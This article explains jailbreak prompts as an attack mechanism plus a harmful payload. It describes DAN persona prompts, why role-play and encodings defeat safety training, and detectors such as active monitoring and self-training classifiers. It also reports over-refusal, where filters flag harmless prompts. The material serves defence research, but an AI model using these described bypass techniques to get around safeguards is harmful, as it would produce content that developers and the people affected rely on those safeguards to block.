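# Attack Mechanism and Harmful Payload: The Two Parts of a Jailbreak Prompt and How Defences Target Each

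## The two parts of a jailbreak prompt

A jailbreak prompt is text that gets a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce something its developer trained it to withhold. Most jailbreak prompts have two parts. The attack mechanism gets the model to break its rules, and the harmful payload states what the attacker wants. A defence can target either part, and that choice largely determines which attacks it catches and which innocent users it blocks.

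The rules come from training. A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it will continue a request for a scam email as readily as a request for a sonnet. Developers then train it further to act as a helpful and harmless assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers those people prefer. The part of this training that concerns harm is called safety training. Users see its effect in refusals, which are replies in which the model declines the request.

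A refusal is a learned tendency that depends on the wording of the whole input, so rewording the input can make refusal more or less likely. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes how early attackers wrote role-play scenes or used several languages, encodings and broken-up text to make their prompts differ from the inputs on which developers had fine-tuned their models.

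### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, covers any way of getting a model to ignore, circumvent or override its safety behaviours and produce outputs it should withhold. This includes tampering with the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Tampering requires a copy of the model, while prompting requires only a chat window. Either way, the attacker achieves an alignment bypass, meaning the model does what its safety training would otherwise make it refuse.

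People confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection so often that the software developer Simon Willison titled a post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" (Willison (2024)). Prompt injection concerns models inside applications, where the developer writes standing instructions called the system prompt. The user adds a message, and the application adds data such as emails, web pages or the output of other programs. Models receive all of this as one sequence of text and do not reliably separate instructions from data. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides the instructions of the application or its user. The injection is direct when the attacker types it as the user, and indirect when it arrives in the data.

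Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey that organizes a field), define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and a prompt injection by how it works. Forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because no safety training forbids naming a competitor. If someone gets forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt, that is only a jailbreak, since there was no instruction to override. Many attacks are both.

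The difference matters most for agents, which are models that can act through tools such as email or a file system. An attacker who injects instructions into an agent may not need to bypass its alignment. If the agent already has permission to send files, the attacker only has to redirect that permission. This is called capability abuse, and it involves no request that the model was trained to refuse. The payload of EchoLeak, an injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, was an ordinary action.

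### Mechanism, payload and result

A harmless example shows the two parts. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and has trained it never to reveal an ending. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the chatbot refuses. The reader then writes a long passage that tells the chatbot to play a character with no such rule, and puts the same question at the end. This time the chatbot names the murderer.

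The passage is the attack mechanism, the part of the input that gets the model to break its rules or depart from its assigned task. The question is the payload, the part that states the content or action the attacker wants. The butler's name is the result, what the model produces or does in response.

The payload is distinct from the result, because a mechanism can work without producing what the attacker wanted. For example, the model might drop its rule but name the wrong character. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the result the attacker wanted, and a low rate can have more than one cause. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 20 attacks against 11 models. On the five models they ran with full access to the internals, 20.3% of prompts drew a harmful answer when asked plainly but not after an attack had rewritten them. On the six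 models they could only query, the figure was 4.2%. Some rewritten requests were too hard for the model to understand, so the failure of those attacks is little evidence that the model is safe.

Piet and colleagues write a malicious prompt *x* as

x = e ‖ p

where *e* is the exploit (their word for the mechanism), *p* is the payload, and ‖ means that one follows the other. The formula makes reuse easy to see. Hold *e* fixed, leave a slot for *p*, and the result is a template. A template that works with many different payloads is a universal jailbreak, and the persona prompts known as "Do Anything Now" aimed at exactly this. The attacker swaps the placeholder for a request and changes nothing else. In a single-purpose jailbreak, by contrast, the author writes mechanism and payload together to serve one request. Piet and colleagues leave these out of their study. They argue that a prompt nobody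 can reuse costs more per attack, and they believe that most jailbreaks in the wild are universal, though they offer this as a belief and not a count.

The vocabulary comes from software security. Rapid7's *Glossary* for the penetration testing tool Metasploit defines an exploit as a program that takes advantage of a specific vulnerability, and a payload as the code that runs once the exploit has succeeded. Metasploit users choose the two separately, so one exploit can serve many purposes. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) applies the same distinction to prompt injection, separating the payload from an "execution trigger" that gets the model to treat the payload as instructions.

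The analogy is loose because a software exploit finishes its work before the payload runs, whereas a language model reads the mechanism and payload as one text, and each can affect how the other works. The two parts also don't always sit end to end. The triggers in *Neural Exec* mostly wrap around the payload, with one piece before it and one after. An encoding rewrites the payload's own letters, so the mechanism and payload occupy the same words. The formula is a useful simplification, but it fits encoding attacks less well.

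Damianakis and Psounis offer more fine-grained terms in PIAtlas, their taxonomy of prompt injections. In their running example, an attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address.

- The request is the behaviour the attacker wants: the notes go out.
- The payload is the words that state the request.
- The construction is how the rest of the text works on the model. It has six parts that an attacker can vary while the request stays fixed: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how legible it is to inspection, the reason given for complying, the situation or role, and the form the response must take.
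- The delivery is how the text reaches the model: in the user's message or in data, by email or web page, as writing or speech, in one turn or several.

Construction corresponds closely to the attack mechanism. Delivery is separate from both the mechanism and the payload, because an attacker can move the same text from an email to a web page without changing what it asks for or how it works on the model. PIAtlas therefore records placement separately and gives the text the same class wherever it appears. Delivery still matters to a defender because text in a web page should have no authority to give instructions, however harmless the request, and an application can enforce some of that without judging the text.

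Experimenters can also separate the two parts and recombine them, which is the best reason to treat the split as more than a convenient description. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) starts with 100 harmful requests, each of which drew an explicit refusal when asked plainly, and puts each one unchanged into nine families of published attack, including claims of authority, fiction, personas and encodings, for a total of 900 prompts. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) instead keeps four role-play wrappers fixed and varies the request, placing either a harmful request or a harmless counterpart in the same position. The counterparts were hard to write. One still contained a harmful request, and nobody outside the project validated the rest.

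Mechanisms also leave their own trace in the text. Damianakis and Psounis instructed a text encoder, a program that turns text into coordinates, to represent how a prompt is built and not the request it contains. They then grouped attack templates by those coordinates. Agreement between the groups and the PIAtlas classes was about halfway between chance and a perfect match, so detectors have a signal to look for, but an imperfect one.

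### Four kinds of prompt

A prompt may or may not contain a mechanism, and its payload may be harmful or harmless, which gives four cases. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) builds a training set, WildJailbreak, that covers all four, with harmful and harmless prompts in both plain ("vanilla") and "adversarial" form. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) uses the same four types and includes a good harmless pair. The plain prompt asks about getting to the point in business meetings, and in the adversarial one, someone with a fear of passing time asks a famous intergalactic negotiator the same question. The table also shows how two hypothetical checks would judge each case, one that looks only for a mechanism and one that looks only at the payload.

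| | Harmless payload | Harmful payload |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | The plain question about meetings. Neither check flags it. | A plain harmful request. Only the payload check flags it. |
| Mechanism present | The intergalactic version. Only the mechanism check flags it. | A jailbreak. The mechanism check flags it, and so does the payload check if it can find the payload. |

The intergalactic story has only the form of an attack mechanism, because there is no refusal for it to get around. A check on form wrongly flags harmless fiction like this and lets through harmful requests made in plain words.

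Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, comes close to checking only for the attack mechanism. According to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's documentation, it labels a prompt malicious if the prompt explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the content is harmful. On a private English benchmark, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks (the true positive rate) while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless inputs (the false positive rate). At that rate, a popular service would wrongly block 10,000 out of every million harmless prompts.

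Detectors can wrongly flag harmless prompts much more often when the prompts involve role-play. *SelfGuard* (2026) reports testing jailbreak detectors for image-and-text models on 218 harmless prompts that assign the model a role, a style or some constraint. JailDAM flagged about 34% of them, two versions of HiddenDetect flagged 9% and 11%, and SelfGuard's own detector flagged 7%. SelfGuard's detector also looks for toxic meaning and for mismatches between picture and text, so its 7% does not isolate the effect of checking for an attack mechanism.

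A payload check should do the opposite, passing the intergalactic negotiator and stopping the plain harmful request. One example is Llama Guard 4, another Meta classifier, which sorts prompts and responses into safe and unsafe and lists the categories of content they violate, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. But an attack mechanism can hide the payload from the classifier as well as work on the model. The safety classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) missed several harmful prompts that buried the request in elaborate fiction or a persona. It missed some others that were harmful only in light of earlier conversation, which it never received. A fair number of its recorded misses were not really misses, such as a request for personal data about Frodo Baggins that one benchmark had labelled as harmful.

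Payload checks also make mistakes on plain harmless prompts, which should be the easiest case. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The question is harmless, but it uses the vocabulary of a harmful request. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that even filters built on large models, which go well beyond keyword matching, react to word patterns that resemble harmful content. When a model or its filters reject harmless requests like the shopkeeper's, it is called over-refusal. To train models against this, WildJailbreak includes 50,050 plain harmless prompts that look or sound unsafe. It also includes 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

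Running both checks does not solve the problem. If the operator blocks whatever either check flags, it also blocks the intergalactic negotiator prompt. If the operator blocks only what both flag, harmless fiction gets through, but so do plain harmful requests, which the model must then refuse itself. That may be tolerable, since safety training handles plain requests best (a small Microsoft model in *The Missing Compliance Class* refused 98 of the 100 bare requests), but the operator still has to detect the payload inside the wrapping.

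### Where a defence can act

A defender has four places to intervene between the attacker's text and the harm:

- On the mechanism in the input. A detector looks for overriding, personas or disguise before the model answers.
- On the payload in the input. A classifier judges what the prompt asks for, sometimes after another step has stripped away the text around it.
- On the output. A classifier reads what the model wrote and withholds it if it is harmful, whatever mechanism produced it.
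- On the action. The software around an agent limits what the agent may do, or asks a person first.

Other methods involve training the model on more attacks or monitoring its internal activity while it processes a prompt. These may also respond to the mechanism, the payload or both, and it is not always obvious which.

The order of the list matters for agents because, as Hong and colleagues point out, an output check cannot undo a tool action that the agent has already executed. Output checks can also cause problems in chat. One crude filter that Hong and colleagues tested, which searched for disallowed phrases, cut harmful outputs substantially but damaged answers to ordinary open-ended questions.

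Some defences limit what an agent can do, on the assumption that some attacks will get through. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) discusses Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which would let an unsupervised agent have at most two of three properties in a session: it handles untrusted input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. Willison likes the rule but objects that an agent with only the first and third properties can still do harm. Meta has since changed its label for such pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

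That pessimism is based on adaptive attackers, people who know or can observe a defence and change their attack in response. Willison reports that researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against Prompt Guard, fixed attacks succeeded 26% of the time and adaptive ones 94%.

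## Do Anything Now: role-play prompts that accept any request

"Do Anything Now", or DAN, is a persona prompt that users began sharing within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It tells the model to play a character with no rules, repeats this in several forms, and tells the model to stay in character. Some versions add a game in which the character loses points for refusing. The prompt doesn't mention fraud, weapons or any other harmful subject, so it is a clear example of an attack mechanism that is separate from its payload.

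### 1,405 prompts from the wild

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered prompts from Reddit, Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, all posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 of the 15,140 prompts as jailbreaks, mostly because the posters had tagged them that way. To check these labels, three people independently labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost completely. Most contributors were amateurs, and 79% of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once.

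The researchers then grouped the prompts by how many edits it would take to turn one into another. This produced 131 families, 11 of which had at least nine members. The original DAN and its close copies formed the earliest and most widespread family, which circulated from January to October 2023. Later families added other tricks, such as claiming the model was running in developer mode.

To see how well the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 large families, 55 in all. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, 390 in all. They combined every prompt with every question five times, for 107,250 attempts, and tested six models. An attempt succeeded only if the response answered the question, so a general description of the topic didn't count. For GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, some of the success rates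 were:

| Subject | Question asked plainly | Average of the 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| Health consultation | 60.0% | 61.6% | 99.3% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | 100% |
| All 13 subjects | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |

The bottom row, which people tend to quote, is a poor guide to what the personas did. On fraud, the mechanism accounts for nearly all the success. On political lobbying, the model already answered almost every question without a persona, and the average persona made it slightly less helpful. In one case, the model declined to write campaign emails because the character it was playing existed for a different purpose. A usage policy can forbid a subject that the model was never effectively trained to refuse, and a jailbreak test on that subject measures very little.

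These results are for 2023 models, and the prompts began to fail that same year. Their average success rate was 68.5% against the March version of GPT-3.5 and 67.1% against the June version, but only 10.3% against the November version. Success on plainly asked questions barely moved, from 41.0% in March to 41.6% in November, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter about the subjects themselves. The persona text was triggering the refusals. When Shen and colleagues used the failed prompts to ask for the sum of one and one, the model refused that too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. The change targeted the attack mechanism and depended on its wording, since small edits to the most effective prompt raised its success from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

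*Objective Matters* (2026) still uses DAN as a test, applying it unchanged to every prompt in an evaluation of fine-tuned models. The old personas are probably a weak threat to well-defended commercial models by now. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 28 jailbreaks, including several that use personas, and found that most fail against the classifiers Anthropic runs alongside its models. Reusable mechanisms in general are still a serious problem, however. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which relays OpenAI's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before the 2026 launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. Penligent does not say whether any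 of them used a persona.

### Why playing a character can defeat a refusal

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, offer two explanations for why safety training fails, and most later work starts from them.

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them compete, so that a refusal would be a very implausible continuation or a clear failure to follow instructions.

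Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the model's initial training. The model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form, such as an encoding, without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues classify DAN as a case of competing objectives. The instructions for playing the character look harmless, and a model learns to follow harmless instructions. The prompt also asks the model to begin its answers with the character's name. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so once a response opens in the voice of a character who never refuses, a refusal becomes unlikely.

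Researchers tested instructions of this kind separately on GPT-4, using 32 harmful requests. When told to open with an eager phrase, the model gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when told to open with a neutral greeting. Rules against using the usual language of refusal led to harmful answers to 25%, while reversing those rules led to none. The effect clearly depended on which instructions the prompt contained.

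The two explanations also imply different results for stronger models. If an attack relies on a skill that safety training did not cover, it should work better on models that have more skills. Encoded requests fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 mostly could not read them, while GPT-4 read them and gave harmful answers to 34%. Role-play worked less well on the stronger model. A popular persona called AIM succeeded on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 75% of requests to GPT-4. That favours competing objectives, although GPT-4 had also received more safety training, which may explain some of the drop.

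AIM never succeeded against Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from the same period. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role-play. If training on examples of role-play can stop role-play attacks, then the coverage of safety training matters (the concern of mismatched generalisation), as well as the conflict between objectives that they argue is built into how developers train models. The training also led Claude to refuse a harmless control request inside the same personas. It did not stop attacks that used other mechanisms, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks in the study worked on Claude.

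Competing objectives probably explain why a persona works on a model that has not been trained against it, and mismatched generalisation probably explains why training against some mechanisms leaves a model vulnerable to others. The evidence for both is indirect, because Wei and colleagues could observe GPT-4 and Claude only from outside. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as insufficiently understood. Studies of models' internals, cited in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, give some support to competing objectives. They found that certain jailbreaks weakened refusal while the model still registered the request as harmful.

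### Separable parts that still affect each other

A user can swap the payload in a DAN prompt freely, but the persona may not work equally well on every payload. In an invented example, template A succeeds on 80% of fraud requests and 10% of weapons requests, while template B succeeds on 40% of each. On a test with equal numbers of both, A averages 45% and B averages 40%. The averages make A look more dangerous, although B is four times as effective on weapons requests, which presumably worry the developer more.

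Even the ranking depends on the mix of requests. If a fraction *w* of the test concerns weapons, then

A's average = 80(1 − *w*) + 10*w* = 80 − 70*w* (in per cent),

while B's stays at 40. B comes out ahead once *w* exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. A benchmark's author can reverse the result without touching either template.

Real templates are uneven in the same way. On Google's PaLM 2, the average jailbreak prompt in Shen and colleagues' test raised the success rate for requests about illegal activity from 12.7% to 49.3%, but lowered it for pornography from 69.3% to 44.6%. The most effective prompt reached 53.3% on pornography and at least 76% on each of the other 12 subjects.

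The mechanism can also affect the quality of the answer. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The model had not refused, and a common way of scoring jailbreaks counts that as a success. Their alternative, StrongREJECT, has a language model grade each response:

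score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer that is neither specific nor convincing. Souly and colleagues compared these scores with the judgments of five human raters on 1,361 responses. A simple search for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01. When they ran 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden requests, most scored far lower than the papers that introduced them had suggested.

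A low score could mean that the model was still partly unwilling or that the mechanism had made it less capable. Souly and colleagues separated these possibilities with two experiments. They gave the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any drop in quality had to come from reduced ability. They also wrapped 171 harmless multiple-choice questions in the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the mechanisms best at overcoming refusal tended to produce worse answers.

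Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss on questions with known answers. Nobody can easily mark the quality of instructions for a weapon, but anyone can mark arithmetic. So they took models that could do school mathematics, made them refuse it, broke the refusal with a jailbreak, and checked the sums. They define the jailbreak tax as

tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

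and count only the responses in which the model did not refuse. This keeps the quality of an answer separate from the chance of getting one. A model that scores 80% normally and 60% when jailbroken has paid a tax of 25%.

The loss of accuracy varied widely across the eight attacks. With PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until it gets through, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from about 94% to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliant dialogue reduced accuracy very little, but it succeeded less often. An attack's success rate did not consistently predict how much accuracy the model lost.

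To check that this result did not depend on artificial refusals, Nikolić and colleagues also reworded mathematics problems to involve bombs or drugs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The control problems were reworded to involve unicorns and magic potions, which were just as odd but gave the model no reason to refuse.

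None of the eight attacks was a fixed persona like DAN. PAIR may use role-play, but it writes new surrounding text for each request, and this can confuse the model even when the question stays intact. The 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested are closer to DAN, because all of them are templates. Zhu and colleagues applied them to harmless biology benchmarks on five Claude models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, and the strongest, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, lost 7.7%. Ciphers, which the weaker models often could not decode, caused most of the loss. Jailbreaks based on role-play or injected instructions reduced accuracy by less than 10% on every model above Haiku.

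This conflicts with Nikolić and colleagues, who found that the tax did not fall between Llama models of 8 and 405 billion parameters. The results may differ because the attacks differed, or because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best. The newer result is more relevant to fixed personas, and it is bad for defenders because a strong model loses little of its ability by playing a character. Once a persona gets past the refusal, the answer is likely to be about as good as the model can give. However, Zhu and colleagues warn that harmless questions are only a proxy for harmful ones.

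A template's measured success rate also depends on how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested DeepInception, a template that places the request inside layers of science fiction, on three small open models. It succeeded 66% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, 37% according to a language model applying StrongREJECT's criteria, and 0% according to a classifier trained on human preferences. They do not claim to know which judge is right. They also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak mechanism, to Llama 2 a hundred times each, and the StrongREJECT-style judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A fair test of a template therefore has to give the plain request the same number of tries.

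### When the fiction is the request

DeepInception is a story, but it is also a reusable template like DAN. In other prompts, the fiction is what the user wants, as when a novelist asks for a chapter in which a pickpocket teaches an apprentice to work a crowded station. Removing the fiction would leave no chapter to write, and replacing it with a question about tax fraud would change the request.

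A defender can therefore roughly tell the two apart by removing the fictional text and checking whether a complete request remains. A DAN prompt still contains one, which the defender can judge separately. With the novelist's prompt, the defender has to decide whether the chapter itself would do harm, which depends mainly on how much usable detail it contains. The hard cases are in between, when someone asks for a story to get the working method that a character will explain. Such a prompt is a single-purpose jailbreak, with the mechanism and payload in the same sentences.

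Attack taxonomies draw part of this distinction. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, in *Guarding the Guardrails*, separate role play, in which the model plays a particular character, from fictional framing, in which the request sits inside a joke, story or imagined scenario. They note that attackers often combine the two. But their categories describe how an attack looks, so a reusable template and a one-off story can both count as fictional framing.

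Jailbreak prompts also resemble harmless fiction prompts in practice. When Shen and colleagues mapped their 15,140 prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, many of which also asked ChatGPT to play a character.

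## JailbreaksOverTime: testing a suspected template with other payloads

When a jailbreak and a piece of harmless fiction look alike, a defender can test the suspected template with other payloads. A template like DAN should still work, while an ordinary story prompt should not. In April 2025, Piet and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, published a detector that uses this method, which they call active monitoring. Using a dataset of dated prompts, they compared it with a text classifier that retrains itself every week.

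### The prompts and their dates

The dataset runs from February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted on them. Archived copies of the site show how popular each template was but not how often it was used, so Piet and colleagues simulated the users. They drew ten prompts for each day. About half the draws imitated novices, who favour the templates with the most votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, who favour those gaining votes fastest. Of the 76 templates available, two were never drawn, and the other 74 appear about 40 times each on average.

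The remaining jailbreaks come mainly from JailbreakHub, the public release of the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected. Piet and colleagues found its labels too unreliable for training a detector, so they reclassified 2,674 supposed jailbreaks, partly by keyword and partly by hand.

| What the prompt turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universal template without a payload | 866 | 32% |
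| Universal template with a payload | 72 | 3% |
| Single-purpose role-play, found by keyword | 1,036 | 39% |
| Anything else | 700 | 26% |

The last row includes more single-purpose prompts, harmful requests with no attack mechanism, harmless prompts, and notes on how to use a template.

Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in the wild are universal, but single-purpose prompts outnumber universal ones in their own data. They could still be right about how often people use each kind, because thousands of people can copy one template. The counts may also be unrepresentative, because all 1,036 role-plays came from one site, FlowGPT. The study can't settle the question, because Piet and colleagues removed the single-purpose prompts before testing.

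Nearly all the universal templates came without a payload. Piet and colleagues added a different harmful request to each of these, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising requests. The requests come from the same pool throughout, so if the jailbreaks become harder to detect over time, the attack mechanisms must have changed.

The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Piet and colleagues looked for jailbreaks among them by running every prompt through Mistral 7B, a small open model, and reading the 1,200 that drew a toxic answer. They found 54 jailbreaks, or about 0.27% of all the prompts. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because this check would miss any jailbreak that failed on Mistral.

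### Swapping the payload

Active monitoring has four steps:

1. **Keep the prompts that drew a harmful answer.** OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier for harmful text, checks each answer. This is cheap and removes most harmless prompts.
2. **Separate the template from the payload.** GPT-4o-mini, given a few worked examples, returns the prompt with a placeholder where the payload was, along with the payload itself. It did this correctly 95% of the time. In the other cases it refused the task or missed part of the payload, which often still left a usable template.
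3. **Insert other payloads.** The system puts ten known harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends the results to Mistral. Each request concerns a different type of harm. Piet and colleagues chose requests that Mistral refuses when asked plainly but answers inside well-known jailbreaks.
4. **Count the types of harm.** The moderation service labels each answer, and the system flags the template if the answers contain at least five types of harm.

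If *t* is the template, *q*₁ to *q*₁₀ are the test payloads, and *H* gives the set of harm types in Mistral's answer, then

score(*t*) = number of distinct types in *H*(*t*, *q*₁) ∪ … ∪ *H*(*t*, *q*₁₀)

and the system flags *t* when the score is 5 or more.

The system excludes single-purpose jailbreaks because it counts types of harm rather than harmful answers. Suppose a long story leads up to one violent scene, and the system replaces the final request with a question about fraud. Mistral may still write the violent scene instead of answering the question. If it does this ten times, all ten answers are harmful, but they contain only one type of harm, so the score is 1. Mistral may also refuse the new question, because the story does nothing to elicit an answer to it, and the score is then 0. In both cases the prompt passes, even though the original version produced harmful content.

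So active monitoring tests whether a mechanism can be reused. It discards the original payload, whereas methods such as RePD extract the payload to judge it.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, but only 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The difference comes from the first step, which drops any prompt with a harmless answer. Some of those prompts contained weak templates, and missing them does little damage. Others had a mild payload, or were so long that Mistral had almost no room left to reply. When Piet and colleagues retested the dropped templates with ten new payloads, some worked well. They expect the system to catch these templates soon afterwards, when someone uses them with a more harmful request.

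Some false alarms came from plain harmful requests. Mistral sometimes answers these without any jailbreak, and when it does, it tends to answer the ten test payloads too. Others came from innocent requests. One user asked for a shorter version of an amateur shark wrestler's online profile. The moderation service wrongly flagged the answer, and GPT-4o-mini then treated most of the profile as the payload, leaving a "template" that was little more than an instruction to shorten a sentence. Mistral presumably produced harmful text when the test payloads replaced the profile.

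### Drift and a classifier that trains itself

The rival detector is the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, fine-tuned to classify prompts. It reads only the prompt, so it can block a jailbreak before the main model answers. Active monitoring has to wait for an answer and then generate up to ten more, so it is better suited to surveillance.

Piet and colleagues trained the classifier on one month of labelled prompts and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The pool of payloads stayed the same, so this is drift in the attack mechanisms. The exact speed of the drift depends partly on the simulation. For example, a JailbreakChat template enters the data only on the day its vote count peaked, although people could have used it earlier.

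To keep up with the drift, Piet and colleagues had the classifier label each week's new prompts, treated those labels as correct, and trained a new classifier on all the prompts so far. They also tried retraining with the true labels, which would be far too expensive to collect in practice.

| Training | Jailbreaks caught at 1% false positives | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
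| Weekly, with its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The classifier's own labels worked as well as the true ones because jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's jailbreaks were similar enough to earlier ones for the current classifier to label them correctly. For comparison, Meta's Prompt Guard, which Piet and colleagues did not retrain, caught 86.9% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate.

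Self-training was less reliable with less data. When it started from one week of labelled prompts instead of a month, the classifier caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than one that was never retrained, and it could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues also tried to save money by retraining on only the half of the data the classifier was least certain about. Detection fell to 97.8%, again below the classifier that was never retrained.

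The repeated templates probably helped too. Once a JailbreakChat template is in the training data, later copies differ only in their payload. The 99.7% therefore measures how well copies are recognised more than how well new mechanisms are. Recognising copies is still useful, because many users copy a template from a website.

### Attacks that neither detector had seen

Piet and colleagues then tested both detectors on two automated attacks that do not appear in the dataset. GCG adds a string of characters, often meaningless to a human reader, that a computer has optimised to overcome refusal. AutoDAN also generates its attack text automatically. They paired 24 GCG strings and 32 AutoDAN strings with 50 harmful payloads each, and about three-quarters of the resulting prompts drew a harmful answer. Of those successful prompts, the detectors caught:

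| Attack | Active monitoring | Self-training classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |

The order reverses because the classifier detects wording that resembles its training data, whereas active monitoring tests how the text affects a model. Most of active monitoring's misses came from the separation step, where GPT-4o-mini had trouble isolating mechanisms that were partly nonsense.

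The classifier and active monitoring can work together. Of the jailbreaks that the classifier missed in the main dataset, 57% got a harmful answer, and active monitoring could detect three-quarters of those. Running it automatically on everything the classifier passed raised detection from 99.8% to 99.9%, but also raised false positives from 1% to 1.1%. On a dataset with few new kinds of attack, that gain doesn't justify the extra false positives. Piet and colleagues suggest instead that analysts review what active monitoring finds and add any new type of jailbreak to the classifier's training data.

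However, adding examples of a new attack can make a detector worse at catching others. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector that reads a model's internal activity and compares each prompt with a bank of stored examples. They replaced 200 of its 800 harmful examples with examples of one suffix attack. With Llama 3 as the protected model, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of 11 other attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the suffix attack also got worse. A fine-tuned text classifier may behave differently, but an operator who updates one should check that it still catches the old attacks.

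### False alarms in a million prompts

Jailbreaks are rare in ordinary traffic, so a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are jailbreak attempts:

| | Active monitoring | Self-training classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 81.5% | 99.7% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacks caught | 815 | 997 |
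| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7.5% | 50% |

In general, if a fraction *π* of prompts are attacks, *T* is the true positive rate and *F* is the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *πT* / (*πT* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

When *π* is this small, *F* matters much more than *T*. If active monitoring caught every attack, the share of its alarms that are real attacks would rise only from 7.5% to 9.1%. If it instead caught the same number of attacks as now but cut its false positive rate to 0.1%, the share would rise to 45%.

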